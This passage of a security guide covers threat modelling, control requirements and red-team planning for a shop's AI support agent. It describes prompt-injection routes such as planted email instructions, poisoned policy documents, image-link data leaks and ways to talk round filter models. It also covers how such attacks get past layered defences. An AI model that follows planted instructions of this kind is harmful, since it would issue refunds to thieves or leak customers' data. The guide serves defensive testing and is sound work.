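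MAESTRO would have encouraged a team to follow the attack from the data layer through the model to the user's software, though Huang published it only in February 2025, after Aim Labs had found the flaw. An analyst could have used ATLAS to name the individual techniques. Reddy and Gujral assign the attack's steps to five entries in the 2023 edition of the LLM Top 10, from prompt injection to overreliance. A team that gave each entry to a different person could therefore have examined all five without seeing the whole attack.

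The best warning might have been an earlier Copilot flaw, described in *Trust No AI* (2024), which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. That attack also began with an email, collected private data and hid it in a web address, but the user had to click a link. Anyone updating Copilot's threat model after the fix could have asked whether the same data might leave without a click.

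All of this is easier to see in hindsight, and nobody has tested these methods on Copilot with people who didn't know the answer. Microsoft's three defences suggest that it had anticipated planted instructions and outward links. Its threat model may have been sound and its defences too weak, which only testing can show.

### How well threat models find real flaws

Threat models are hard to grade because nobody has a complete list of the threats to a real system. Researchers usually compare them with an expert's model, but experts disagree and overlook things. Adamov and colleagues instead used two practice applications built with known flaws. They gave each threat-modelling tool the design and its data flow diagram, but not the list of flaws. An expert then judged how many of the flaws were covered by the threats each tool listed.

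Researchers compared Microsoft's tool with their own, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5 and a library of threat catalogues that includes STRIDE, ATLAS and the LLM Top 10.

| Application and tool | Flaws covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud application, Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| Cloud application, ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Banking application, Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 56% |
| Banking application, ThreMoLIA with the diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73% |
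| Banking application, ThreMoLIA with some project documents | 54 of 63 | 86% |
| Banking application, ThreMoLIA with more documents | 52 of 63 | 83% |
| Banking application, the last two results merged | 58 of 63 | 92% |

The language model's advantage extended beyond the ten flaws in the AI customer support. Of the other 53 flaws, Microsoft's tool covered 35 (66%) and the merged ThreMoLIA result covered 48 (91%). Better documentation also helped, but adding even more slightly lowered the score.

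These figures measure recall, the share of real flaws that a tool finds, but not precision, the share of its listed threats that are useful. A tool that listed every published threat would score 100% but leave its users to sort through them all. Adamov and colleagues rightly argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, but a team with limited time still needs to know how much of the output it can ignore. Adamov and colleagues also tested their own tool, and GPT-5's training data may have included the practice applications. They renamed both applications to reduce the risk that this affected the results.

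The merged result also shows why repeated runs can give false confidence. The two runs covered 54 and 52 flaws, and 58 between them, so both covered 48. The overlap method for estimating how many systems are missing from an inventory would put the total number of flaws at 54 × 52 ÷ 48, or 58.5. On that estimate the runs had found almost every flaw, but the application had 63 known flaws. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, and two runs of one model probably miss many of the same flaws. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a tool that generates diagrams of possible attacks, warns that even models from two different families can share blind spots, so it has human experts review the results. It also acknowledges that its language models can invent threats that don't apply, but doesn't measure how often.

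Older studies were less encouraging. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3, on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some that weren't among the 745, but their analysis lacked an expert's depth and reliability. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on sorting threats to 5G mobile networks into the STRIDE types, and the best was 72% accurate. Those models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have overtaken.

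*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight small, freely available models on a similar sorting task, using 52 configurations and six threats. None was reliable enough for the task, and extra training on security or telecommunications texts didn't consistently help. The study is useful to a company that wants to run a small model on its own computers, but it shows little about the most capable models. Sorting threats is also less important than identifying them. If someone at the shop has identified the risk of a stolen refund, the shop can still fix the refund tool even if it labels the threat "spoofing" instead of "elevation of privilege".

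Automation may be most dependable for the first question, what the team is working on. *ACaM* (2026) tests ways of identifying an agent's capabilities automatically. It scores them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Across ten agents, a language model alone averaged 0.81, static analysis, which examines code without running it, averaged 0.94, and the two together averaged 0.97. On the agent that static analysis handled worst, adding the language model raised the score from 0.66 to 0.89. Such a check could help the shop notice when a developer gives the agent a new tool.

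The shop would benefit from having a strong language model draft the list of threats from the data flow table, then having people remove those that don't apply and add any that are missing. The draft would probably include the leak through the staff screen. It would be less likely to include the customer who keeps claiming that parcels never arrived, unless someone had told the model that support staff used to watch for such people.

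### People, time and upkeep

The facts behind the shop's six threats came from different people. The developers knew about the missing ownership check and the vouchers. A support worker knew about false claims, and whoever maintains the staff screen knew that it loads images. The head of customer service has to attend the discussion as the agent's owner, because some remedies will slow down replies to customers and only the owner can accept that. A security engineer can lead the discussion, but working alone would probably have missed half of the threats. If a supplier built the system, the team needs the supplier's written answers in place of the developers' input.

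A useful first threat model needn't take long. *Quickstart*, part of an online playbook based on MAESTRO and OWASP's multi-agent guide, describes how to produce a minimum version in 30 minutes. It allows five minutes each for the business context, the layers, the trust boundaries and quick remedies, and ten for the main threats. That would suit the shop's warehouse script. The support agent needs longer because someone has to read the refund tool's code. A more realistic plan for it would be two two-hour meetings, with a few days between them to check facts, and another day to write up the results.

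Keeping the model current is harder, since developers can change an agent in an afternoon. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, observe that companies already run live agents that have no threat models. They propose making threat modelling part of the automated process that checks and releases new code. The shop could keep a file of approved tools and permissions with the agent's code, and block any release that doesn't match it. A developer who added a tool for changing delivery addresses would have to update the threat model before release.

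Some changes never pass through that process. The supplier may replace the language model, a manager may let ten more people edit the documents, or the payment company may introduce instant refunds. The shop should therefore date the threat model and review it after any such change, after an incident or a relevant new attack elsewhere, and at least once a year. A review can start with the data flow table. If the table is still correct and complete, the team can go straight to the threats. But if someone has connected the agent to the shop's telephone line, for example, the team needs to examine a new flow that lets unknown callers send input to the model.

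## Setting control requirements and verifying them

The support agent's threat model contains six testable statements, and all six are still false. The developers now have to choose controls that would make them true and write each control as a requirement that can clearly pass or fail. Someone who didn't build the agent should then do the control verification, which means showing that the live system meets each requirement, because developers tend to test the cases they had in mind when they wrote the code.

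### From a threat to a requirement someone can check

The table takes three of the shop's threats through these steps.

| Threat | Control | Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy a reviewer | How it could pass on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen refund | Ownership check inside the refund tool | The tool issues a refund or voucher only if the order's owner has logged in, or entered a code sent to their registered address, in the past 30 minutes | With only customer A logged in, direct calls to the tool for customer B's order fail, for refunds and for vouchers | The tool has a "customer verified" field, and the model fills it in |
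| Leak through the staff screen | Block on outside content | Opening a message sends requests only to the shop's own server | A recording of the browser's traffic while the reviewer opens test messages containing outside images | The list of permitted sites includes a service that fetches other addresses on request |
| False returns policy | Second person's approval of edits | The agent's document search returns an edited policy only after someone other than the editor approves it | A harmless test edit stays out of the search results until a second employee approves it | Staff approve edits in the document system, but the agent's search index copies unapproved drafts every night |

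The first row depends on where the refund tool gets its information. The tool should get the customer's identity from the login system, by a route that the model can't write to. Suppose the developers instead add the "customer verified" field and tell the model to set it to "yes" once a customer has proved their identity. The code would refuse every request marked "no", so the design document could truthfully describe an ownership check, and a demonstration would probably go well. But a stranger who fools the model could get the field set to "yes" and pass the check.

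Testing the agent by email could also mislead the reviewer. If they ask for someone else's refund and the model refuses, it may have refused only that time, and the tool behind it may still issue the refund when called. In a better test, the reviewer replaces the model with a short script that requests the worst actions the tools offer, such as refunding customer B's order or looking up B's address, and checks that the surrounding software refuses each one. The script behaves like a model that an attacker has completely taken over. The software should give the same answer each time, so the developers can rerun a few dozen such cases before every release.

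Controls that depend on people need evidence over a longer period. The test edit confirms that the software waits for a second employee's approval, but assessing whether that employee reviews the changes requires the approval records. For example, a manager who approved 40 policy changes in a minute was not reviewing them.

### Designing for a model that attackers will fool

All three controls work outside the model, in line with the main design principle of the 2026 LLM Top 10. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide by the security training company HackerDNA, quotes the project's leaders as wanting a system in which "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and where its output may go.

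Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers can largely avoid, but that the common view now is that it's unavoidable. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that it is more practical to limit what a manipulated model can do, because those limits are permissions, which software can enforce the same way every time.

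According to Constantin, Wilson recommends using read-only tools instead of general connectors, making requests under the user's own limited identity, putting a policy check between the model and whatever it can affect, and requiring human approval for anything hard to reverse. Making requests under the user's identity would change the support agent most, because its single account can refund any order.

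*C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a pre-release draft of the agent chapter in OWASP's verification standard, makes the idea more exact. An agent has its own permissions, the customer it acts for has others, and the software should allow an action only if it falls within both:

allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ customer's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the part that two sets have in common. The agent may refund up to £50 without approval, and a logged-in customer may claim refunds on their own orders. The intersection of these permissions allows only refunds of up to £50 on that customer's orders. A stranger who hasn't logged in has no permissions over any order, so the intersection is empty, whatever request their email causes the model to make.

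None of this technology is new, and Mend.io points out that security teams have used minimal permissions, short-lived credentials and spending limits for twenty years. It also argues that a component can't limit its own damage, and that a checker built on the same model as the system it checks will share its blind spots. Mend.io sells independent checking, but its argument applies equally to free checkers.

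The project's leaders say they can now support the principle with evidence, because incident data influenced the 2026 list. The incidents do show agents causing harm through actions that someone had permitted. But OWASP hasn't compared organisations that contain their agents with organisations that don't, so nobody knows how much loss containment prevents. The case for containment is mostly logical. If the refund tool rejects a request, no refund is issued, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model.

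### What code can guarantee and a model can't

Some controls are rules in ordinary software, and others rely on a model to detect an attack or follow an instruction. The next table compares what each type can guarantee for the shop.

| Control | What decides | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership check | Code | No refund unless someone has proved ownership | A thief has taken over the customer's mailbox |
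| Approval of refunds above £50 | Code holds the payment until a person decides | No large refund without a decision by a person | The approver stops reading, or the thief asks for £49 |
| Block on outside links and images in the staff screen | Code | Opening a message sends nothing to an outside site | Data leaves in the text of an ordinary reply |
| Daily cap on model spending | Code | The bill stops at the cap | Genuine customers wait once an attacker has used up the budget |
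| Filter for planted instructions | A model | Nothing about any particular email | New wording gets past it |
| System prompt that forbids refunds to strangers | The agent's own model | Nothing, though the model may usually comply | Text in an email overrides it |

The guarantees in the first four rows hold only if the code is correct and cannot be bypassed. If refunds and vouchers use separate functions and the developers add the ownership check only to refunds, the thief can still ask for a voucher.

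A filter's weakness is easy to underestimate because its catch rate can sound so high. Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious emails, and each email has the same independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 emails and 95% for 300. Sending 300 emails costs almost nothing. A real attacker would probably need fewer, since they can change the wording after each failure. HackerDNA notes that an attacker can also talk round a second model assigned to police the first.

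A daily cap limits the damage however many emails arrive, but the shop has to choose which refunds it covers. A £500 cap on all automatic refunds would leave genuine customers waiting by mid-morning, because about 170 of the shop's 200 daily refunds are for £50 or less, and even at £10 each these would total £1,700. A £500 daily cap on vouchers is more practical if few genuine customers choose them. At £40 a voucher, a thief could then take at most 12 a day, worth £480.

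The filter is still worth having. If every email that reached the agent succeeded, a thief could use up the voucher cap with 12 emails. A filter that stops 99% of them would raise that number to about 1,200, which staff would probably notice. The filter therefore lowers the expected loss and gives staff time to respond, while the cap limits the worst case. An organisation runs into problems when it treats the filter as a substitute for the ownership check.

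### Using AISVS to find missing requirements

A team that writes requirements only from its own threat model will leave out whatever that model leaves out. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* provides a catalogue to check against. Version 1.0 contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters and is based on OWASP's older Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) for web applications.

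| Chapter | Relevance to the support agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Training data integrity and traceability | Mostly a matter for the model's supplier |
| 2. Input validation | Emails and documents that enter the model's input |
| 3. Model lifecycle management and change control | What happens when the supplier releases a new version |
| 4. Infrastructure, configuration and deployment | The shop's server and its settings |
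| 5. Access control and identity | Who can use, change or impersonate the agent |
| 6. Supply chain security for models | Where the model and its components come from |
| 7. Model behaviour and output control | Replies to customers and text on the staff screen |
| 8. Memory, embeddings and vector databases | The internal document store |
| 9. Orchestration and agentic security | Refunds, approvals, budgets and the agent's own credentials |
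| 10. Model Context Protocol (MCP) security | Only relevant if the tools connect through MCP, a common protocol for linking agents to tools |
| 11. Adversarial robustness | Resistance to deliberate attacks on the model |
| 12. Monitoring, logging and anomaly detection | The log of tool calls and alerts about unusual refunds |

The shop can mark a requirement as not applicable, but it should record why. It doesn't train a model, so most of the requirements in the first chapter become questions for the supplier. Until the supplier answers them, the shop is only assuming that the supplier handles those requirements.

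*序文*, a pre-release version of the standard's preface, explains that each requirement starts with "Verify that" and that a tester, inspector or auditor must be able to judge objectively whether it has been met. The preface also excludes general application security, such as login sessions and protection against SQL injection, and tells organisations to apply ASVS alongside the standard. In the stolen refund example, the new ownership check relies on a login page, which is ordinary web software. A flaw in that page would let thieves pass as customers even if the agent met all 191 AISVS requirements.

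#### Choosing a level

Each requirement has a level. Level 1 covers basic controls that every AI system, including internal tools, should have. Level 2 is for production systems, customer-facing systems and systems that process personal data. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries and other valuable targets that face sophisticated attackers. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems.

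The support agent meets every criterion for Level 2. The warehouse manager's script also qualifies, because it reads customers' addresses. The shop's decision to give the script only a standard review doesn't change this, because the level determines which requirements apply, while the review path determines how thoroughly someone checks them. The marketing tool handles only public product details, so Level 1 is probably enough.

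In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, a commentary from the assurance company LRQA, Beard also treats Level 2 as the default for production and reserves Level 3 for systems where the business impact, regulation or pressure from attackers justifies it. A team can also adopt individual requirements from the level above. For example, a small shop has little reason to meet all of Level 3 but may want Level 3's strictest rules on payments.

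#### Three requirements and how to check them

OWASP's accompanying wiki lists audit steps, evidence to collect and known gaps for every requirement. The checks below are examples for the shop. The first requirement comes from version 1.0, but the other two come from the draft chapter, so their numbers and wording may differ in the released standard.

| Requirement | How a reviewer could check it |
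|---|---|
| "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule" (C9.4.3, version 1.0) | Read the schedule, compare it with the dates of the last few changes, and confirm that the previous password no longer works |
| "Verify that circuit breakers terminate execution on budget violations" (9.1.3, draft) | Give a test copy a budget of three tool calls, send it an email that needs five, and check that it stops after three |
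| Access decisions must be "enforced by application logic or a policy engine, never by the AI model itself" (9.6.4, draft) | Have a script in place of the model claim that customer A owns customer B's order, and check that the tool refuses |

The first requirement is easy to verify but easy to meet without much benefit. The organisation sets the schedule, so changing the agent's password once every ten years would pass. The shop has to specify a maximum interval, such as 30 days, and be able to justify it.

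The same requirement shows why a reference needs a version number. In the draft, 9.4.3 covered tamper-evident logs, and the rule on credentials had a different number. OWASP therefore recommends the form v1.0-C9.4.3. It has locked the text of version 1.0 and is working on version 1.01, which may add, remove or change requirements.

Beard confirms that the released chapter on agents still covers budgets, human approval, permission checks at run time and ways to stop an agent, so the draft is a useful guide to what these controls involve. A scope note divides human approval into the gate that blocks the action, the policy that defines which actions need approval, and the log of approvals. Each needs its own evidence. For example, the shop could have a gate that works correctly but applies only to refunds above £5,000 because nobody updated the policy.

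The gate also has to ensure that the shop pays what the approver approved. Otherwise the agent could show a £60 refund to customer A, wait for the click and send the money to someone else. The draft requires the approval screen to show the complete details, and the software to bind the approval to them cryptographically. One way is to calculate a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only software with a secret key k can produce:

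tag = MAC(k; order, amount, recipient, context, n, t)

Here the context identifies the agent, its user and the conversation, n is a number that the software uses only once, and t is the time the approval expires. Before paying, the refund tool recalculates the tag from the payment it is about to make. If the agent has changed the recipient, the tags don't match and the tool blocks the payment. The tool also rejects an approval if its n has already been used or t has passed. In the draft, the gate is a Level 1 requirement but all these protections are Level 2, so an approval button that meets only Level 1 might still let the agent switch recipients.

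The draft also requires the software that runs the agent to enforce a spending budget for each task, so one overall cap where requests enter the system doesn't count. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security explained to ReversingLabs that a single request can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. If the shop accepted 100 emails an hour and each could trigger 50 model calls, that limit would permit 5,000 calls an hour. Cohen recommends budgets per user and per session, as well as limits on steps, tool calls and time.

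### Why a mapping doesn't prove coverage

Many organisations must meet several standards at once, so publishers produce mappings between them. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes version 1.1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM), which has 247 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with mappings of this kind. The Cloud Security Alliance's web page for the previous edition, *AI Controls Matrix*, lists mappings to two ISO standards, NIST's AI risk framework and AIC4, a German catalogue. In September 2026 OWASP announced a crosswalk that links its AI guidance to established security and compliance frameworks.

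If the shop has tested its ownership check, it can use these mappings to find every standard that covers access control and reuse the evidence for each. However, meeting a mapped control does not mean that the shop has dealt with the threat.

One row of Open Security Architecture's mapping, *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, places AC-03, "Access Enforcement", beside three AICM controls: DSP-17, IAM-16 and MDS-07. Someone has judged the four controls to be related. The row doesn't show whether they require the same thing, and it can't show whether the shop's refund tool enforces any of those requirements.

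Suppose T is the set of measures that a threat requires and C the set that a mapped control covers. A mapping indicates that the two overlap, but the shop needs to know how much of T it has covered:

coverage = |T ∩ C| ÷ |T|

The bars mean "the number of measures in". Preventing stolen refunds might take four measures: an ownership check, a safe destination for vouchers, a daily cap and an alert. If the mapped control covers only the ownership check, coverage is 25%, and only if the shop has implemented the control properly.

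Chains of mappings are even less reliable, because A can overlap with B, and B with C, without A and C having anything in common. A list entry on excessive agency might map to a control on access rights, which might map to a clause in another standard about reviewing staff accounts each year. Each link is reasonable, but the account-review clause has no bearing on a stranger's email.

Some catalogues also set requirements at a different level from the threat. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* includes A&A-01, which requires an organisation to establish, document, approve and maintain audit policies, and review them at least once a year. That is sensible and an auditor can check it, but the shop could comply fully through good paperwork while its refund tool paid strangers. Auditors following the guidelines should apply professional judgement,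 so a careful one might well ask about the tool, although the control's wording doesn't require it.

Mappings also start from published entries, so they miss any threat that no list contains, such as the shop's customer who keeps claiming that parcels never arrived. It is safer to start with the six threats, write and test a requirement for each, and only then look up which catalogue entries the evidence supports.

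### Enforcing and recording limits while the agent runs

The shop can build its checks into each tool, which is practical with four tools and one agent. A company with 50 agents from a dozen suppliers would have to write the same refund limit many times, in products whose code it may not control. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* argues for a separate layer that examines every tool call before it runs and allows it, denies it or requires approval. This layer would use fixed rules rather than guardrails that a model may interpret inconsistently.

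The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to give such layers a common design. According to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it defines hooks, which are points in an agent's operation where outside software can step in, and how safety policies act through them. *Agent Control Standard*, the project's software repository, calls the agent that does the work the Observed Agent and the software that supervises it the Guardian Agent.

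If the shop adopted the standard, a refund might proceed as follows.

1. The model requests a £60 refund, and the agent program pauses at a hook.
2. The program sends the guardian the request, including the order, the amount and the task that led to it.
3. The guardian compares the request with the shop's policy, which requires approval above £50.
4. The program waits for a person, and pays or refuses according to the answer.
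5. The system records the request, the decision and the email that started the task.

The record would link each refund to the email that caused it, which the shop's present log can't do. ACS builds on existing formats for logs and security events, so ordinary monitoring software should be able to read the record. It also provides for a live inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources, which would help the shop notice when a developer adds a tool.

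The standard is at an early stage. Its launch announcement, carried by Business Wire in May 2026, described it as an open-source project that no single company owns. On 2 September, OWASP announced the standard's donation to the GenAI Security Project. The published version was 0.1, a public preview consisting mainly of definitions and documentation. In the repository's roadmap, working agent instrumentation and a sample guardian are planned for version 1. Changes that would let MCP, and a similar protocol for communication between agents, support denying and modifying actions are planned for version 3.

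A buyer should ask what a supplier means by "supports ACS". A product can implement a small mandatory core and leave out optional layers such as the live inventory, according to *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, a blog post by Pillar Security, which contributes to the standard. The supplier may also mean Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a separate project with the same abbreviation, which defines eight points at which software can check an agent and four verdicts: allow, warn, deny and escalate.

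Microsoft's specification also covers failures of the check itself. A system that "fails closed" blocks the action if the check can't produce a decision, while one that "fails open" allows it. The shop should make its refund system fail closed, and test this by switching the guardian off and requesting a payment. A reviewer should also find out whether the guardian applies fixed rules or uses a language model. If it uses a model, the reviewer should class the control with the filters, even if it follows an official standard.

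### How a system can meet every requirement and still fall

Suppose the shop now meets all its requirements. A thief buys a batch of stolen email passwords, opens customers' mailboxes and finds their order confirmations. The thief writes to the support agent from those accounts, enters the codes the shop emails to them and asks for £40 vouchers for faulty goods. The ownership check passes, no refund reaches the £50 approval limit, and the daily total stays under £500. Every control works as specified, but the attack still succeeds, and the shop loses up to £480 a day, or £14,400 before the monthly check. Containment has helped, because the shop could previously have lost £60,000.

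The gap here is in the requirements, where "owns the order" became "can read a code sent to the registered address", which is easier to test but isn't the same thing. Most requirements involve a similar substitution. If the requirement is to have an injection filter, for example, a reviewer can confirm that the filter exists and runs without learning how it copes with a determined attacker.

An attack can also get past a set of controls that would each pass assessment on their own. An assessor who examined Microsoft's three defences against attacks like EchoLeak one at a time might have approved them all, yet the attack bypassed all three. Requirements usually describe single controls, so finding a way past several requires a tester who pursues a goal using any combination of techniques that works.

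Larry Maccherone of Lumenize goes further. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces it afresh each time it runs, and that the security industry will respond to OWASP's advice by piling up gates and approval steps. Maccherone would focus instead on detecting failures quickly, finding their cause and adapting the system. This is a fair criticism of using approval for everything, but it applies less to caps, because the shop can limit vouchers to £500 a day without predicting what the agent will do with them. The stolen mailboxes example supports the case for quick detection. An alert on repeated voucher claims for faulty goods could end that fraud within a day or two, while another approval rule might only lead the thief to claim smaller amounts.

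Verification results also go out of date, faster for some controls than for others. If the supplier replaces the language model, the ownership check still works, but earlier results for the system prompt are a poor guide to how the new model will behave. Adding a tool leaves the model unchanged but may give the agent a way to pay or send data that none of the existing checks cover.

The reviewer should therefore record whether the control passed, the version tested, the date, the evidence and what the control leaves open. The red team can start with the gaps listed in that last field. For the ownership check, the field would read "anyone who controls the customer's mailbox", and for the staff screen, "data in the text of a reply".

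## Planning and running a red-team test

Red-team testing checks whether an attacker can get the shop's money or its customers' data even if control verification shows that each of the support agent's controls works as specified. Authorised testers adopt a goal that a real attacker would have and pursue it by any route the rules allow, including routes that no requirement covers.

### How it differs from other tests

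Suppliers sell several kinds of test under similar names. The table shows what each would tell the shop.

| Test | What people do | What the shop would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | Give several models the same fixed tasks or attacks and compare the scores | Which language model best resists planted instructions |
| Vulnerability scan | Run a tool that sends many known attacks and flags suspicious responses | Whether the agent falls for well-known tricks |
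| Penetration test | Look for as many exploitable flaws as possible in an agreed system | Flaws in the login page, the refund tool and the staff screen |
| Red-team test | Pursue a harmful goal with any permitted combination of techniques | Whether a thief can obtain a voucher, and how soon anyone notices |

Published attack success rates, such as those from the competition Dziemian and colleagues ran, can help the shop choose a model, but they don't show how secure the refund tool is, because no contestant attacked it.

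The terms "red teaming" and "penetration testing" overlap in practice. usd's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), a commentary by a German testing company, notes that German-speaking customers would usually call the services OWASP describes penetration tests. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) also extends "red teaming" to cover biased, offensive and false output. A contract should therefore describe the work, since "red teaming" could mean an afternoon of automated scanning or a month-long simulated theft.

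### Four areas to test

The guide divides the work by the part of the system under attack. The third area is "infrastructure" in the guide's summary and "system" in its detailed plan.

| Area | What it covers | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model alone, including its biases and its resistance to attack | Send planted instructions straight to the supplier's model |
| Implementation | The system prompt, filters, document retrieval and access to tools | Add a false returns policy to the document store and see whether the agent applies it |
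| System | Other software, hosting, suppliers' components and the effects of the model's output on them | See whether a reply can make the staff screen contact an outside website |
| Run-time behaviour | People and other software that rely on the agent in daily use | See whether approvers still read refund requests when hundreds arrive at once |

This division helps the shop decide where to fix a problem. OWASP gives the example of a model that writes an image link containing private data. Developers can restrict what the model writes and have the surrounding software clean up web addresses. If testers try the attack on the model alone and then on the whole system, they can see whether the software stops an attack that gets past the model.

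The shop can't retrain its supplier's model, so it should spend little time on the first area. Attacks that work on the bare model are still useful as test cases for the finished agent. Some tests don't need the model at all. For example, a tester can check an output filter faster by feeding it forbidden text than by getting the model to write some.

### The eight phases of a test

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides the work into eight chronological phases, from planning to remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, describes each phase as it stood in the draft that OWASP opened for comment in July.

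| Phase | Work | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Agree on objectives, skills and rules | The head of customer service approves the test plan |
| Reconnaissance | Learn how the target behaves and what defends it | Testers write as ordinary customers and note what the agent asks them |
| Attack surface mapping | Chart every route by which someone can reach or influence the system | Testers compare the threat model's data flows with the running software |
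| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | Testers try to obtain vouchers and other customers' addresses |
| Persistence | See whether an effect outlasts one session or leads to greater powers | Testers delete a false policy and check whether the agent still uses it |
| Impact assessment | Work out what the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread | Testers estimate how many orders the same method could reach |
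| Reporting | Score the results reproducibly and explain them to each audience | Developers get the details, and the owner gets a one-page summary |
| Remediation | Fix the flaws, add ways to detect the attacks and keep successful attacks as tests | Developers repair the refund tool and rerun the attack before every release |

A search index may keep a copy of a policy after someone has deleted the original. The shop's testers could easily overlook this kind of persistence because the agent remembers only the current email thread. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* advises testers to check that a deleted or corrected document also disappears from the index and from any temporary copies. It also recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because a limit that holds in the first message may fail by the tenth. The shop's testers should therefore keep some email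 threads going for at least ten exchanges.

The phases do not have to run strictly in order. If the testers discover during exploitation that the agent also reads attachments, they have to return to the map and add that route.

The manual covers a whole engagement, while the OWASP AI Testing Guide supplies individual test cases for applications, models, infrastructure and data. Each case sets out what to test, how to test it and what a system should do to pass. Direct and indirect prompt injection have separate cases, so a tester who has only typed attacks into a chat window can see that indirect injection also needs testing. OWASP lists the guide as an incubator project, its label for work at an early stage.

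Shared test cases make it easier to compare two suppliers or repeat last year's test. They can't include facts such as the shop's sequential order numbers, so the testers have to adapt them. If a case involves hidden instructions in a document, the shop's team has to decide which document, who could have edited it, and which customer request should lead the agent to retrieve it.

### Why "test for LLM01" is a poor objective

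An objective should name a harm that someone could observe. "Test for LLM01" names a technique instead, so the test can raise a false alarm or miss a real harm. The table compares it with "cause a refund to an account the customer does not own", where vouchers count as refunds.

| What happens in the test | Result under "test for LLM01" | Result under the refund objective |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the agent answer in rhyme | Success | Failure |
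| Planted text makes the model request a refund, but the refund tool refuses | Success | Failure, though worth recording |
| A tester guesses an order number, politely asks for a voucher and receives it | Failure, because the email contained no planted instructions | Success |
| Planted text makes the agent send a tester someone else's voucher | Success | Success |

The third row would cost the shop the most. A team that looked only for prompt injection might never try it, or might leave it out of the report as someone else's responsibility. The second row is still useful to developers because it shows that the model complied and only the refund tool prevented a loss.

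With the refund objective, the testers also know when they can stop. Nobody can finish testing for LLM01, because there is always another way to word an attack. For the refund objective, the team can report that two people tried for six days and obtained no voucher, or that they obtained one on the third day.

List entries remain useful as labels on the finished findings. They let the organisation compare results across systems, and a supplier may ask for them.

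### A one-page plan for the support agent

The test's objectives come from the six threats in the shop's threat model. Each objective needs a success condition that someone can check in the records, so that testers and developers don't argue afterwards about whether an attack worked.

| Objective | Success condition |
|---|---|
| Cause a refund to an account the customer does not own | The payment or email log shows money or a voucher reaching the testers for an order they had no right to claim on |
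| Obtain another customer's address | An email to the testers contains a unique marker hidden in an invented customer's address |
| Get the agent to apply a false returns policy | The payment log shows a refund that only the false policy allows |
| Leak data through the staff screen | A web server run by the testers receives a request containing the marker |
| Run up an unlimited bill | The agent keeps calling the model after it reaches the daily spending cap |
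| Get repeated false claims paid | A third claim of a missing parcel from one address within 90 days pays out, and the approval log shows no decision by a person |

The rest of the plan covers how the testers may work. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Target | A separate copy of the agent with the live system's model version, prompts, tools, permissions and filters, but a £20 daily cap on model spending |
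| Attacker access | Days 1–2: an email account only. Days 3–4: the design documents and code as well. Days 5–6: one customer's mailbox and one document editor's account |
| Accounts and data | 20 invented customers with 60 orders, the payment company's test mode, and vouchers that the live shop won't accept |
| Limits | No real customer data, no attacks on the model supplier's or payment company's own systems, and no deception of staff outside the approval test |
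| Stop conditions | Real customer data appears, real money moves, the live inbox slows down, or someone sees signs of a real intruder |
| Team | Two outside testers, one of them a web specialist; a support worker who knows refund fraud; a developer on call; the shop's security engineer as lead |
| Budget | 12 tester-days at £1,000, £500 for model use, and eight days of staff time |
| Output | Urgent findings the same day, and a full report within a week |

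Anyone on the team can halt the test, and the lead then calls the head of customer service. The lead should get written permission from the model supplier if its terms require it, since an unexplained stream of attacks could get the shop's account suspended.

#### Choosing the attacker's access

A tester who starts with only an email account gives the shop a fair picture of what a stranger could do in two days. A real attacker may have two months, so part of the test should give the testers a head start. OWASP recommends such tests for applications closely tied to business processes. In a grey-box test, the testers have some inside knowledge, such as the design. In an assumed-breach test, they start with access that an attacker might already have gained.

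The last two days matter because the ownership check accepts anyone who can read a code sent to the customer's mailbox. Breaking into mailboxes is a separate skill that criminals clearly have, so it makes more sense to give the testers a mailbox and see how much they can take before an alert goes off.

Success conditions must also account for this attacker. A thief who controls the customer's mailbox receives the voucher at the correct address, so a program that only compares addresses will record nothing unusual. The lead must therefore list in advance which accounts the testers control and which orders they have no right to claim on.

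#### Preparing the copy

Before any attack, the team should check that a genuine customer can still get a refund, because a broken test copy that refused every request would also resist every attack on the refund tool. The team should send its emails through the ordinary inbox so that they go through the same filters as a stranger's. The OWASP AI Exchange warns against sending attacks directly to the model because this bypasses such filters.

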